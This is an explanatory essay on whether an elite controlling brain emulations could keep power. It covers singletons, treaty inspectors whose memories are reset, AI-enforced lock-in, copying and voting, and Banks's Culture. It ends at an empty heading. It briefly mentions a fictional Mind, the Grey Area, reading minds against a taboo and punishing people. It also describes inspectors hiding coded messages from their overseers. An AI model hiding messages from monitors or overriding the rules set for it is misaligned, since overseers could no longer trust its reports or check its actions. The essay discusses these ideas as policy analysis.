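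An elite that controls emulations might also stay in power by deterring attacks. But if a rival's economy started at the same size as the elite's and doubled every month while the elite's stood still, it would be twenty times larger in less than five months. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would still deter a rival that kept growing at that rate for another year.

### What Bostrom means by a singleton

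Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or an upload that became superintelligent and took over. It might not even have a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people followed it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join, and a sufficiently detailed and well-enforced code could coordinate the whole world. So could a reliably enforced treaty. A government of the whole Earth, however, wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

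An elite might protect itself from outsiders without conquering them. The rulers of several countries could agree to return one another's runaway emulations and to stop anyone else from building new ones. Each elite would then keep its power at home, and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to.

### Competition as a threat to what people value

Bostrom considered a singleton mainly as a way to restrain competition, not to keep rulers in office. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued that unrestrained competition among uploads and other artificial minds could gradually eliminate everything people care about, even if no one wanted that to happen. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until the economy is busier than ever but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that spend time on play, art or friendship lose out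 to minds that only work.

A country could tax the minds that only work and use the money to support the others, but it might then lose to a country that didn't. Bostrom therefore concluded that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to change which minds succeed could prevent these outcomes. A singleton could carry out such a policy.

Shulman describes how competitive pressure might build. If an alteration to the emulation software makes workers more productive but carries some risk of insanity or changed values, a lineage of emulations that refuses it may no longer earn enough to pay for its computers. Hanson was less gloomy in 1994. He expected competition to eliminate "frills" that don't increase productivity, but to favour emulations who find life worth living even when it is hard.

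Assadi gives farming as a historical case of a change that competition may have imposed. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win the fights over territory. He identifies three things that could prevent competition from deciding the future in this way: a world government, strong coordination between independent states, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that each state can ignore its competitors. Let $w$ be the chance of the first, $m$ the chance of the second if the first fails, and $d$ the chance of the third if both fail. If competition must decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does so is at least

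$$(1-w)(1-m)(1-d)$$

If each has even odds, the result is 12.5 percent. The formula doesn't imply that such a future would be bad, and Assadi leaves that question open.

A singleton is therefore only one of several remedies, and an elite that set one up could use it for another purpose. The elite could still cite Bostrom's argument to justify taking over, much as the Peace Authority cited the danger of another war.

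### Wars that a superorganism might risk

Shulman gives two reasons why copied people might make a singleton easier to create, one of which concerns war. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but the retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival therefore have a very good reason not to attack. Members of a superorganism accept deletion, and new copies can replace them as soon as there are new computers, which the survivors could build with the spoils of war. Shulman argues that for them the losses would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day. A superorganism might therefore start a war that other societies would avoid, and perhaps win concessions just by threatening one.

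How easily the survivors could replace their losses depends on how fast they could build computers. Growing back from a tenth of the original size takes about 3.3 doublings, which would take a little over three months if the economy doubles every month, two and a half years if it doubles every nine months, and 78 years if it grows 3 percent a year. The retaliation would also have to leave enough mines, factories and power stations to start from.

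The number of powers matters too. If one of three equal powers loses nine-tenths of its resources destroying another, it will be a tenth the size of the third. It will remain a tenth the size if both then grow at the same rate, unless the conquered territory makes up the difference.

In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military implications of uploads beyond the general risks of sudden change. Soldiers with backups needn't fear death, but he regarded this as just another kind of cheap labour, which doesn't determine whether attacking is cheaper than defending. In *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations to fear the destruction of war even if they don't fear dying in it. He also thinks big cities suggest fewer small wars but more big ones.

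The rulers might have backups of themselves in a bunker or an allied country, while their biological subjects would have none. Rulers with backups could start a war that would kill most of the population without much risk to themselves.

### Inspectors who forget

The willingness to accept deletion could also help rivals make peace. Assadi describes two obstacles to agreements between states. Nobody can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, and states often can't show how strong they are without making themselves weaker. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without helping an enemy plan one.

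Shulman's proposal addresses both problems. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies from a different superorganism. They agree to restrict dangerous technology and enforce the treaty as follows:

1. Each state contributes copies of its own trusted officials to joint inspection teams.
2. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering.
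3. Each state lets the teams into its territory, and all the members of a team check what its sensors show.
4. The teams observe and test everyone in both countries for violations.
5. Every member has an independent way to alert the outside world, so corrupting one member doesn't silence the team.
6. Members may send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to hide codes in them.
7. The teams regularly go back to earlier saved states and forget the secrets they have seen.

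The last step means a state could let foreign inspectors into its weapons laboratories without teaching its rival how to attack them. Hanson describes a similar method for individuals. Copies of two emulations go into a "safe" that releases a single bit, so one emulation can learn that it would agree with the other without learning the other's secret.

Shulman thinks many superorganisms could join such a treaty until it became a global singleton. Hanson, in his reply on Overcoming Bias, doubts that shared values would spread to a whole civilisation. The treaty partly avoids this objection because its members don't have to share values with each other. But each superorganism must still be united enough to staff a whole government, which Hanson also doubts.

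### Where the inspectors still need trust

Everyone can read the program, but a host country that supplied the computers running it might alter the chips to spy on the inspectors or show them false pictures, so that all the members would agree about a scene that didn't exist. The states could reduce this risk by building the computers and sensors together, but Eckersley's warning that secure systems may require rebuilding hardware from the ground up also applies here.

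Inspectors also have to find hidden projects early enough for the other states to respond. A project that doubles in size every month could start at a thousandth of its rival's size and catch up within a year.

Each state must also trust its own copies. Loyalty tests would help, but resets would not remove a secret plan that a copy already had when it was saved. The host state has the same worry about a visiting inspector, who could have learned a code before leaving home.

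Short messages only partly solve that problem. If 1,000 teams each sent one freely chosen bit a day, they would send about 46 kilobytes a year, enough for the coordinates of several thousand military sites. A stricter rule could allow only the messages "compliant" and "violation". A spy would then have to raise false alarms to send anything, and the other members would probably notice.

Resetting inspectors' memories also makes them worse at their jobs. A team that is reset every day needs records from earlier inspections to notice that a data centre has been diverting another 1 percent of its processors every month. But clever inspectors can hide messages in those records, as Lusk does in "The Cookie Monster".

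Finally, even if an alarm reveals that a state has cheated, the others still have to stop it, which may be difficult if it is the strongest of them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that states could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between their interests and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This might prevent broken promises, but the states would then depend on having designed the systems correctly.

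### How a dominant institution could last millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument relies mainly on advanced AI, though emulations could fill some of the same roles.

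The institution would have to begin with uncontested military and economic dominance, and want to keep it. If loyal AI systems did every essential job and the institution kept backups of its software and equipment in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. It would also watch the population closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

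In the extreme case, a separate AI could watch each person all the time. The paper cites a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for processors roughly as powerful as a brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. According to the paper, computing should become much cheaper, and far less surveillance would probably be enough.

Natural disasters matter little over a few generations but more over a million years. The paper cites Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At a constant rate, the chance of avoiding this for a million years is

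$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The institution would need to reduce the risk about tenfold to have a 90 percent chance. That seems plausible for a society of machines. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions do much of their damage by blocking sunlight and killing plants, but machines could run on nuclear power.

The paper expresses especially high confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth because the institution could stop all progress. A state with a serious competitor could not safely do that, so this part of the argument depends on dominance. Computer security is the paper's main uncertainty about whether outsiders could threaten a dominant institution. A single attack that would cause only local damage in a divided world might cause worldwide damage in a centralised one.

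### Stopping people from leaving Earth

Shulman thinks a singleton would have to form before people disperse into space, because independent settlers could eventually grow strong enough to threaten the government they left. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that dispersal could also be a kind of lock-in, since global coordination might become permanently impossible with many independent groups travelling in different directions.

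Emulations would need no food or air, so a ship could carry a group of dissidents as stored files, but they would need computers to run on when they arrived. At the 2026 estimate of 20,000 processors per emulation, each person would need about 14 megawatts for the processors alone, dozens of times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce. A government would easily notice a launch large enough to carry that equipment. If an emulation needed only 15 processors, a small group could leave much more easily.

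Hanson expects emulations to be reluctant to travel because physical transport seems so slow to fast minds. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a six-month journey would feel like 500 years. But dissidents could pause themselves until they arrived.

The regime's own colonies could be dangerous too. A governor on Mars who ran at that speed would wait between four days and a month of subjective time for each answer from Earth, so would have to make many decisions alone. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that even colonies too far apart to communicate could keep the same values if each started with stable ones, and that they could agree beforehand on how to settle any differences. If the institution already controlled all the accessible resources in space, unauthorised departures would probably stop being a danger.

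### Whether a world authority is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what people could build rather than what they will. It acknowledges that almost nobody may want an institution that they couldn't later change, and that reaching agreement with other powers seems a much larger obstacle than the economic cost. To use made-up numbers, suppose the chance that such an institution is feasible is 80 percent, the chance that most powers unite is 20 percent, and the chance that a small elite then takes control and tries to keep it forever is 10 percent. The chance of all three is only 1.6 percent, so someone can be confident about feasibility and still think the outcome unlikely.

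Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and international organisations. Assadi notes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the world. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* considers a world government unlikely in the near term, and says the war in Ukraine and the rise of nationalism have made it even less likely.

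Uneven growth could change this. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95 percent. The 95 percent figure seems too high. Britain's economy grew about 17 times larger relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to only about 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a factor of about 108. But a country whose economy doubled every month could reach that in under seven months if nobody else grew.

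Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build human-level AI might become a world government in practice. If its AI quickly designed far more capable successors, whoever controlled the project might be able to disarm every other power. A company would be less likely to gain that power, because its own government could take it over. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless the project shared its models. Advanced AI seems likely to come before emulation. If it does, a world authority might exist before anyone has been uploaded, and an elite with emulations would have to come from inside that authority or get its permission.

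Emulation might reduce the number of independent powers. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson notes that doubling a city's population now makes each person about 10 percent more productive but raises congestion costs by 34 percent per person. Emulations could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so he expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities, or perhaps just one, and expects only a few huge nations to matter. Having so few nations would probably make a world government easier to create, because five countries form only ten pairs that might distrust each other, compared with 19,900 pairs among two hundred countries. But each of the five would be much harder to coerce than a small country is today.

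### The loss of outside correction

Other states threaten a monopoly, but they can limit the damage when a government makes a terrible mistake. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to intervene, take in its emigrants or demonstrate a better system. Suppose ten independent states each have a 10 percent chance of adopting the same ruinous policy. The chance that all ten adopt it is one in ten billion, whereas a single authority has a 10 percent chance of imposing it on everyone. Real states copy one another's mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but it could still be large.

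Having no rivals might also make an authority less popular. In his blog post *World Government*, Hanson argues that a world government could preserve itself more easily than a nation, even if it did harm, because it would face no outside threats. But such threats often unite a nation's people, so he expects a world government to inspire less loyalty and more local complaints. He also thinks it would tend to promise more than it could deliver. He expects the first attempt to end badly and would prefer people to get better at running large organisations before trying.

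An elite with loyal copies in every important post might survive unpopularity that would destroy Hanson's world government. It could then also keep a failing policy much longer.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its territory. An elite could, for example, let one province share emulation technology with all its residents and compare the results with the rest of the country. If the province did better, people elsewhere would want the same, so an elite that cared mainly about its monopoly would have a reason to end the experiment.

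## Would shared or democratic control last longer?

People who shared emulation technology would have no secret to keep, but they would still have to stop any one group from taking it over. They could allow open access, so anyone with enough computers could run emulations. They could create a regulated market, in which private owners compete under laws on wages and ownership. Or they could vote directly on how many copies may exist and who may make them.

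A democracy replaces its rulers on purpose, so it is stable if the rules for replacing them survive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets and democracy will remain the best institutions even in a far future full of artificial minds, partly because democracies can correct mistakes. Voters needn't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect other chances to win. Goldstein and Salib think correcting mistakes will matter more in future, when a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

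### Would competition break up a monopoly?

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness if owners can secure their computers. But under open access, the people with the most hardware could still run the most copies, and an early owner with a lot of hardware might buy up the rest.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that early owners stay dominant. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous initial advantages, yet neither dominates world markets today. When an owner hoards a resource, the high price encourages others to invent substitutes. A democratic government can also break up a company that grows too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. AI may already be a substitute for emulation, since the processors that run one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A company that charged too much for emulated lawyers would lose its customers to AI.

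This argument works better for prices than for political power. A company that fills the police force with its own emulations may be too strong for the government to break up. Competing owners might also combine. Bostrom and Shulman warn that technology that helps people coordinate could help corporations form cartels and resist state regulation. If copies of one person managed all the competing companies, they might not need to meet to agree on prices.

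### What Hanson and Hughes disagreed about

In a 2004 book, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a mailing list in March 2006, and a journal published their exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Much of the debate is about what the essay had recommended. Hanson said he had predicted low wages without celebrating them, had never mentioned a ruling elite, and had suggested taxing uploads to help people who lost out. He explained that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first because it is simplest, then work out what each rule would change. Hughes eventually accepted that Hanson's aim was mainly academic, but still thought the essay had dismissed what voters and governments might do.

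Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition, limit how many copies people could make, and redistribute wealth, perhaps through a basic income. He also proposed labour laws, including a 50-hour week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that uploads must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves. He compared these to the laws that moved children from factories to schools. Those laws also made children less profitable to have, which few people would now consider a good reason to oppose them.

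Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of running an upload only if the law prevented most uploads from existing. Whether that would be a loss is an ethical question that economic models can't settle. Hanson considered it a serious loss because he thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, so nobody wrongs an upload by never creating it.

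Hanson also asked Hughes whom he meant by "the poor". Suppose a lineage has a million copies who each live on $10 a year, while a biological retiree has $10,000 a year. The retiree is a thousand times richer than any one copy but a thousand times poorer than the lineage as a whole. The retiree might still struggle to buy food while each copy had all the computing it needed. Hanson added that a biological person who could become a cheap upload but refuses may have a weaker claim to help. He also suggested that the poorest might be the uploads that the law never allowed to exist. Hughes first answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", but later agreed that whether to count a lineage as one rich person or many poor ones was a serious problem.

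### What it would take to enforce a limit

Hanson illustrates the enforcement problem with an upload called John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. The hardware for each upload costs $1 a year, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies won't report him because they share his plan.

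Smith would save up to $990,000 a year. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of catching him in any year, the fine would have to be about $99 million to deter him. With a minimum wage of $2, he would save only $10,000, and a fine of $1 million would be enough. Mild rules are therefore much easier to enforce. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages to no more than ten times their free-market level.

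Hanson thought that to catch people like Smith, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers it took to make each product. It would also have to stop businesses from moving to countries without the rules, which would require global governance. Hughes replied, "Here we agree." He hoped that better technology would make enforcement cheap enough for voters to choose how much surveillance they wanted, and compared this to cameras that catch speeding drivers. He also admitted that democracies sometimes destroy liberties and waste money on security.

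Bostrom and Shulman likewise conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They want to stop illegal copying and also protect the minds themselves, because an owner could imprison or torture one without anyone else noticing.

An authority strong enough to limit copying everywhere would have most of the powers that a technocratic elite would want. It would know where all the suitable computers were and could access any of them. A group that took over this authority wouldn't need to build its own system of control.

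The danger would grow as computing got cheaper. Smith couldn't hide a copy that needed a large data centre, but if copies could run in an ordinary office, inspectors might have to enter offices too. A democracy could start with modest inspections and need more intrusive ones every year to enforce the same limit.

### Why copying breaks one person, one vote

If one person makes a copy of themselves and the number of copies then doubles every week, there will be about 8.4 million copies after 23 weeks and 16.8 million after 24. By then, the copies would outnumber the electorate of a country with ten million voters.

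The world doesn't yet have enough computers to run emulations in large numbers, but someone using copies to rig an election needs only enough votes to change the result. Suppose an election depends on 100,000 votes, and each emulation runs on 15 processors that together cost $30 an hour. If all the copies run at once and each needs an hour to vote, they would cost $3 million and use 1.5 million processors, about 4 percent of the world's AI processors at the end of 2026. The cheat could delete all the copies that evening.

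Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), which discusses AI systems that might qualify as persons, explains why one person, one vote fails. The rule assumes that people are separate and easy to count, but if a mind can split into copies and merge them again, there may be no definite number of people to count. The problem of splitting applies equally to emulations, though they may never be able to merge.

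The simplest rule would give every copy a vote. It treats a copy with its own job, friends and opinions as a citizen, but it also lets people win elections by paying to run more copies of their supporters. The government could add voters most easily, because the officials who allot the computers could start more copies of its supporters before every vote. Its opponents would then have no reason to accept defeat and wait for the next election. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital majority could take control of property law and welfare payments. If each new copy had a right to a basic income, copying could exhaust the budget.

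Alternatively, each original person could keep one vote, however many copies descended from them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. This stops people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but an elite could still choose whom to scan. It could find 100,000 supporters, pay for their uploads and keep them running for centuries, while its opponents died of old age. The rule is also hard on copies. If a woman has 20,000 of them, each has one twenty-thousandth of a vote, even after living separately for fifty years.

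Hughes suggested that there might have to be two legislative chambers, "one based on personalities and the other on bodies". Suppose a country has ten million biological people and 1,000 uploaded people, each with 20,000 copies. The copies would elect about two-thirds of the chamber based on bodies, but only about 0.01 percent of the chamber based on personalities, where all copies of one person would count as one. If laws had to pass both chambers, neither group could impose its will on the other. But someone who mass-produced copies could win one chamber and block any law, including a budget or a new limit on copying. Two chambers would therefore favour whoever benefited from the laws already in force.

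A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested making new copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years. If the law counted calendar years, an owner could store the copies for 18 years and switch them on for the election. Counting the time a copy had lived would work better. At $30 per hour of experience, 18 years would cost about $4.7 million per vote, which would deter almost anyone. But if hardware cost $1 a year, as in Hanson's example, a vote would cost $18.

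In the *Ideas wanted* comments, someone else asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since it would experience 40 years during a four-year term of government. Another reader pointed out that this would give more power to anyone who could afford more speed. A third proposed that anyone who made an illegal copy should forfeit all their rights and property to the copy. Someone replied that this might not deter an emulation, since it has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy.

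Shulman and Bostrom suggest regulating copying itself, by requiring people to deposit enough money to support each new mind or by issuing a fixed number of permits. Either could prevent a sudden surge in the number of voters. A deposit requirement would still let the rich create more voters than the poor, while permits would give great power to the office that issued them. If that office worked for the government, it could gradually choose who could vote.

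### Would emulations share power fairly?

Giving power to emulations may not be safer than giving it to an unfamiliar AI, even though emulations would have human values. People, Stalin included, care about their own comfort, status and family, and only sometimes about strangers. A person who behaves well in an ordinary job does so partly from conscience and partly because colleagues, courts and voters can push back. An emulation that could copy itself or think a hundred times faster might escape those outside restraints while keeping its old ambitions.

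Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a similar idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people have reason to agree on fair rules partly because they are roughly equal in strength, so that "no one among them can dominate the rest". They are also vulnerable, and others can join together to block their plans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that minds that can copy themselves and live indefinitely may not meet these conditions. Such minds might not need to cooperate, though they could still choose to.

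This suggests limiting differences in speed and numbers as well as choosing decent people. Ten thousand emulations with equal computers might restrain one another as people do now, but one person with ten thousand times as much computing could probably ignore them. Someone would have to enforce equal shares of computing, though, and would have to be stronger than everyone else to do it.

A democracy of biological people could be just as unfair to emulations. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an emulation whose company gives her no vote, property or right to make contracts. It also trains her to have no political opinions so that she won't annoy customers. The company could try to justify this by getting her consent, but consent means little if the company has shaped her values and deceived her about her situation. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that one unusually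 compliant person could be copied to create an enormous, exploited underclass.

Voters might not object to denying emulations civil rights. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the experts' median guess was that 50 percent of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and only 30 percent would support civil rights beyond that. If emulations did most of the work and biological voters refused them any say, those voters would be a ruling elite too, with the same reasons as a technocratic elite to fear a strike or a revolt.

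Giving digital people rights also carries risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting them hold property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. A lineage that could own data centres, for example, might buy enough of them to control the country without breaking any law.

### Why would an elite agree to share?

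Goldstein and Salib describe a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites have extended the vote. When revolution seems likely, the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor know that the rich may stop paying once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise to keep paying believable, because the vote is hard to take back.

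If this is right, an elite has less reason to share power once loyal copies have made revolution hopeless. Goldstein and Salib answer that future weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and that artificial agents will have their own goals and may also demand a share of power. The second answer may be especially true of emulations, who start with human goals. But biological people would probably get better terms by bargaining early, while the data centres still needed human electricians.

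Goldstein and Salib also use a theory that leaders' spending depends on how many supporters they need. A dictator who needs only a few can buy each of them a palace, but a leader who needs half the electorate can't afford that and finds it cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. Copying people could undermine this incentive. If the leader's majority consisted of five million copies of one person, the leader could win by giving those copies what they wanted and ignoring everyone else, even though the election results would look democratic.

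### Checks that an elite could not easily remove

A constitution could divide custody of the saved states. Technicians could encrypt each one and split the key among five custodians, such as a court, a university, a trade union, an opposition party and a foreign government, so that any three could unlock it. Suppose each custodian has an independent 10 percent chance of falling under the rulers' control in a generation, and the public replaces any captured custodians before the next. The rulers would then have about a 0.9 percent chance of controlling at least three in any one generation, and about a 3 percent chance of doing so at least once in four generations. With a single custodian, the chance over four generations would be 34 percent.

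However, divided custody protects minds only while they are stored. Running a mind requires unlocking its whole saved state, and the owner of the computer it runs on could then keep a copy. It would be difficult to split control of a working police force in the same way, but Bostrom and Shulman want something close to it for automated security forces, which they say several groups in society should jointly supervise and control to prevent coups.

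Independent inspectors could check the computers. Bostrom and Shulman would use inspectors that forget what they have seen, as in Shulman's treaty proposal. Within one country, the government might appoint the inspectors, pay them and decide which saved state to start them from. They would be harder to corrupt if the opposition and each large lineage chose their own. The electricity supply could provide another check while each emulation still used megawatts, but one that used 15 processors would need only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

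A right to leave is more complicated for an emulation than for a biological person, because the owner can reload a saved copy of a worker who has left. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore suggests a right to leave some conditions permanently and a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. The worker would also need to pay for the computer she runs on, and the right would help her more in a market with many independent owners than under a monopoly.

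*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) proposes related rights for people whom an AI system models in detail. They could see what the model contains, correct it, export it, delete it and limit who else uses it. If the right to export covered saved states, people could take their own minds to another owner. A right to correct would be more dangerous, because correcting an emulation means editing a person, and an employer could pressure its workers to request the changes it wanted.

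A public register could list how many saved states and running copies each person had. An emulation could look up whether someone was running copies of it without permission, and anyone could compare the totals with the capacity of the data centres. If a centre had room for 1,200 emulations but had registered only 1,000, inspectors would know to check it for unregistered copies. But if the register also gave locations, it would help a dictator find and delete every copy of an opponent. It would be safer to publish only the numbers and leave the locations with separate custodians.

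Actual policy is much less developed. ORF's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), an essay from an Indian think tank, proposes legal protection for brain data, security standards, audits of algorithms that use such data, and supervised trials of brain-computer interfaces. It warns about involuntary cloning, and its proposals could make it harder to scan or steal someone's mind, but it doesn't discuss how copies should vote. *Digital minds governance*, a summary of expert interviews, reports that all 25 experts who discussed international coordination among researchers supported it, but this falls far short of an inspectorate or a treaty.

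An elite in government could repeal a right, close a register or dismiss inspectors within a day. It would find it much harder to seize computers and saved emulations that other people already held, especially if some were abroad. Legal checks would therefore probably last longer if several independent groups could run emulations before anyone needed to rely on the law. But this independence would also make limits on copying harder to enforce, so a society would have to decide whether it feared mass copying more than inspectors controlled by the elite.

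## How does Banks's Culture stay stable, and who rules it?

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote ten books between 1987 and 2012 about the Culture, an imagined society that shares its technology with everyone and has almost no rules, yet has lasted for thousands of years. Its humans live alongside artificial intelligences called Minds, which are far more intelligent than the humans and run nearly everything. Readers therefore disagree about whether the Culture's people govern themselves or just have kind rulers.

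In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that space-dwelling groups from seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years ago. It now has thirty trillion people, most of whom live on Orbitals, artificial rings ten million kilometres around that can each hold about 50 billion people. A Mind usually runs each Orbital, and every starship has one too.

Uploading is an everyday convenience in the Culture. People back up their minds and can return after a fatal accident. They can also send a copy on a trip while they stay at home, then add its memories to their own, though real emulations may never be able to merge memories this way. Some people have their personalities transcribed into AIs before they die. Still, most people accept death after 350 to 400 years because they think it gives life its shape. Nine thousand years is 360 generations of 25 years,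 but only about 25 of these lifetimes.

### Why the Culture lasts

Banks attributes the Culture's stability partly to abundance. Machines too simple to be conscious do all the hard work, so nobody has to exploit anyone, and there is little worth stealing. But some things remain scarce. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points to a concert in *Look to Windward* (2000) with too few seats. People want to attend so badly that they reinvent money, trading tickets for dinner invitations and camping trips. Power over other people is also scarce, and the Culture diverts those who want it into elaborate games, mostly in virtual reality.

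Banks also argues that a distant, self-sufficient ship or habitat is much harder to control than a rebellious town on a planet, which a state can surround. Its rulers can destroy it, but then they lose whatever it produced, and executions tend to create more rebels than they remove. He accepts that rulers may have crushed such revolts many times before the Culture began, but the rebels need to win only once. If the rulers had a 95 percent chance of crushing each revolt, their chance of crushing 45 in a row would be about 10 percent.

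Karnofsky's argument about lock-in has the same form, except that in his the enemies of freedom need to win only once. Both arguments assume that one side's victory is permanent. Banks's rebels could lose their freedom again if a later ruler caught up with them, but he seems to think they would be too scattered to catch. Each of the Culture's largest ships carries all of the Culture's knowledge and can build anything the Culture can. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture survives the first part of a war with the Idirans, a religious empire, by retreating across the galaxy and moving or abandoning whole Orbitals.

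The Culture also lets people leave. When its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a minority called the Peace faction declared itself neutral and split off. The faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals long after the war.

Banks adds two ways to tell when the Culture is failing its people. People can change sex over about a year by wanting to, so if life is better for one sex, that sex will gradually become more common. They can also produce drugs in their own glands at will, so if most people are intoxicated most of the time, something must be wrong with ordinary life. These signals are harder to fake than an opinion poll, and an elite might find them useful too, but they only lead to improvement if whoever runs the society wants to improve it.

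### Manners in place of laws

The Culture has no written laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations and may find sarcastic articles about themselves on the public network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a small robot that follows them for the rest of their life to prevent another murder. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) considers this a plausible extension of the ankle bracelets that courts use now. He argues that such drones would make a criminal justice system unnecessary, which would remove one of the main reasons for having a state. But someone still has to decide who is guilty, and Banks's essay doesn't explain how.

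Custom also limits the population, since each person conventionally gives birth to one child. A commenter on Heath's essay objects that groups who ignored this convention would eventually outnumber everyone else. If a million people doubled their numbers every 50 years, they would match the other thirty trillion after about 25 doublings, or 1,250 years. Another commenter replies that this would matter only if the children kept their parents' views, and many would probably adopt the Culture's instead. That reply wouldn't work for people who copied their minds, because the copies would start with the same views. If a million of them doubled their numbers every day, they would match everyone else in less than a month. Banks doesn't explain why nobody in the Culture tries this.

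Any Mind could read a human brain from a distance, but by custom Minds treat doing so without consent as taboo. The ship Grey Area, in *Excession* (1996), does it anyway. Fandom's fan-written page *Grey Area* describes how the ship searches for people responsible for torture and genocide and punishes them. Other Minds shun it and call it by an obscene nickname. Their disapproval seems to discourage imitators, but it doesn't stop the Grey Area, which has no crew and little apparent need for company. Nobody takes away its equipment, and it still carries a human agent on an important mission.

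Minds keep to the taboo against reading people's thoughts even when it is risky. In *Look to Windward*, an agent of the Chelgrian species visits an Orbital with a weapon hidden in his head. The Orbital's Mind doesn't read his thoughts, and the plot fails because the Culture discovers the weapon by other means. A ruling group with fewer ways to protect itself might not show the same restraint.

### The case that power is shared

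Anyone in the Culture can propose a vote on anything at any time, and everyone the result would affect, including Minds, can cast one vote. Humans who help carry out the decisions usually take turns, and Banks says the Culture tries to give people less access to power the more they want it.

The Peace faction is probably the best evidence for this reading, since few real governments would let dissenters leave with their ships and territory just before a war. The Minds also argue, form factions and sometimes abandon the Culture altogether. According to *Matter* (2008), each writes its own operating system, which makes it harder for one attack to take over many of them. A regime staffed by copies of one person would lack this variety.

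In an interview with the researcher Jude Roberts (2014), Banks said that the Culture oppresses nobody and that its technology was completely at people's command. *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) calls the Culture "a genuine utopia" and its Minds enormously powerful but "amazingly benign". On this view, Minds are more like excellent civil servants than rulers. They do administrative work because they are good at it, and people who dislike the results can vote for something else or move.

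### The case that the Minds rule

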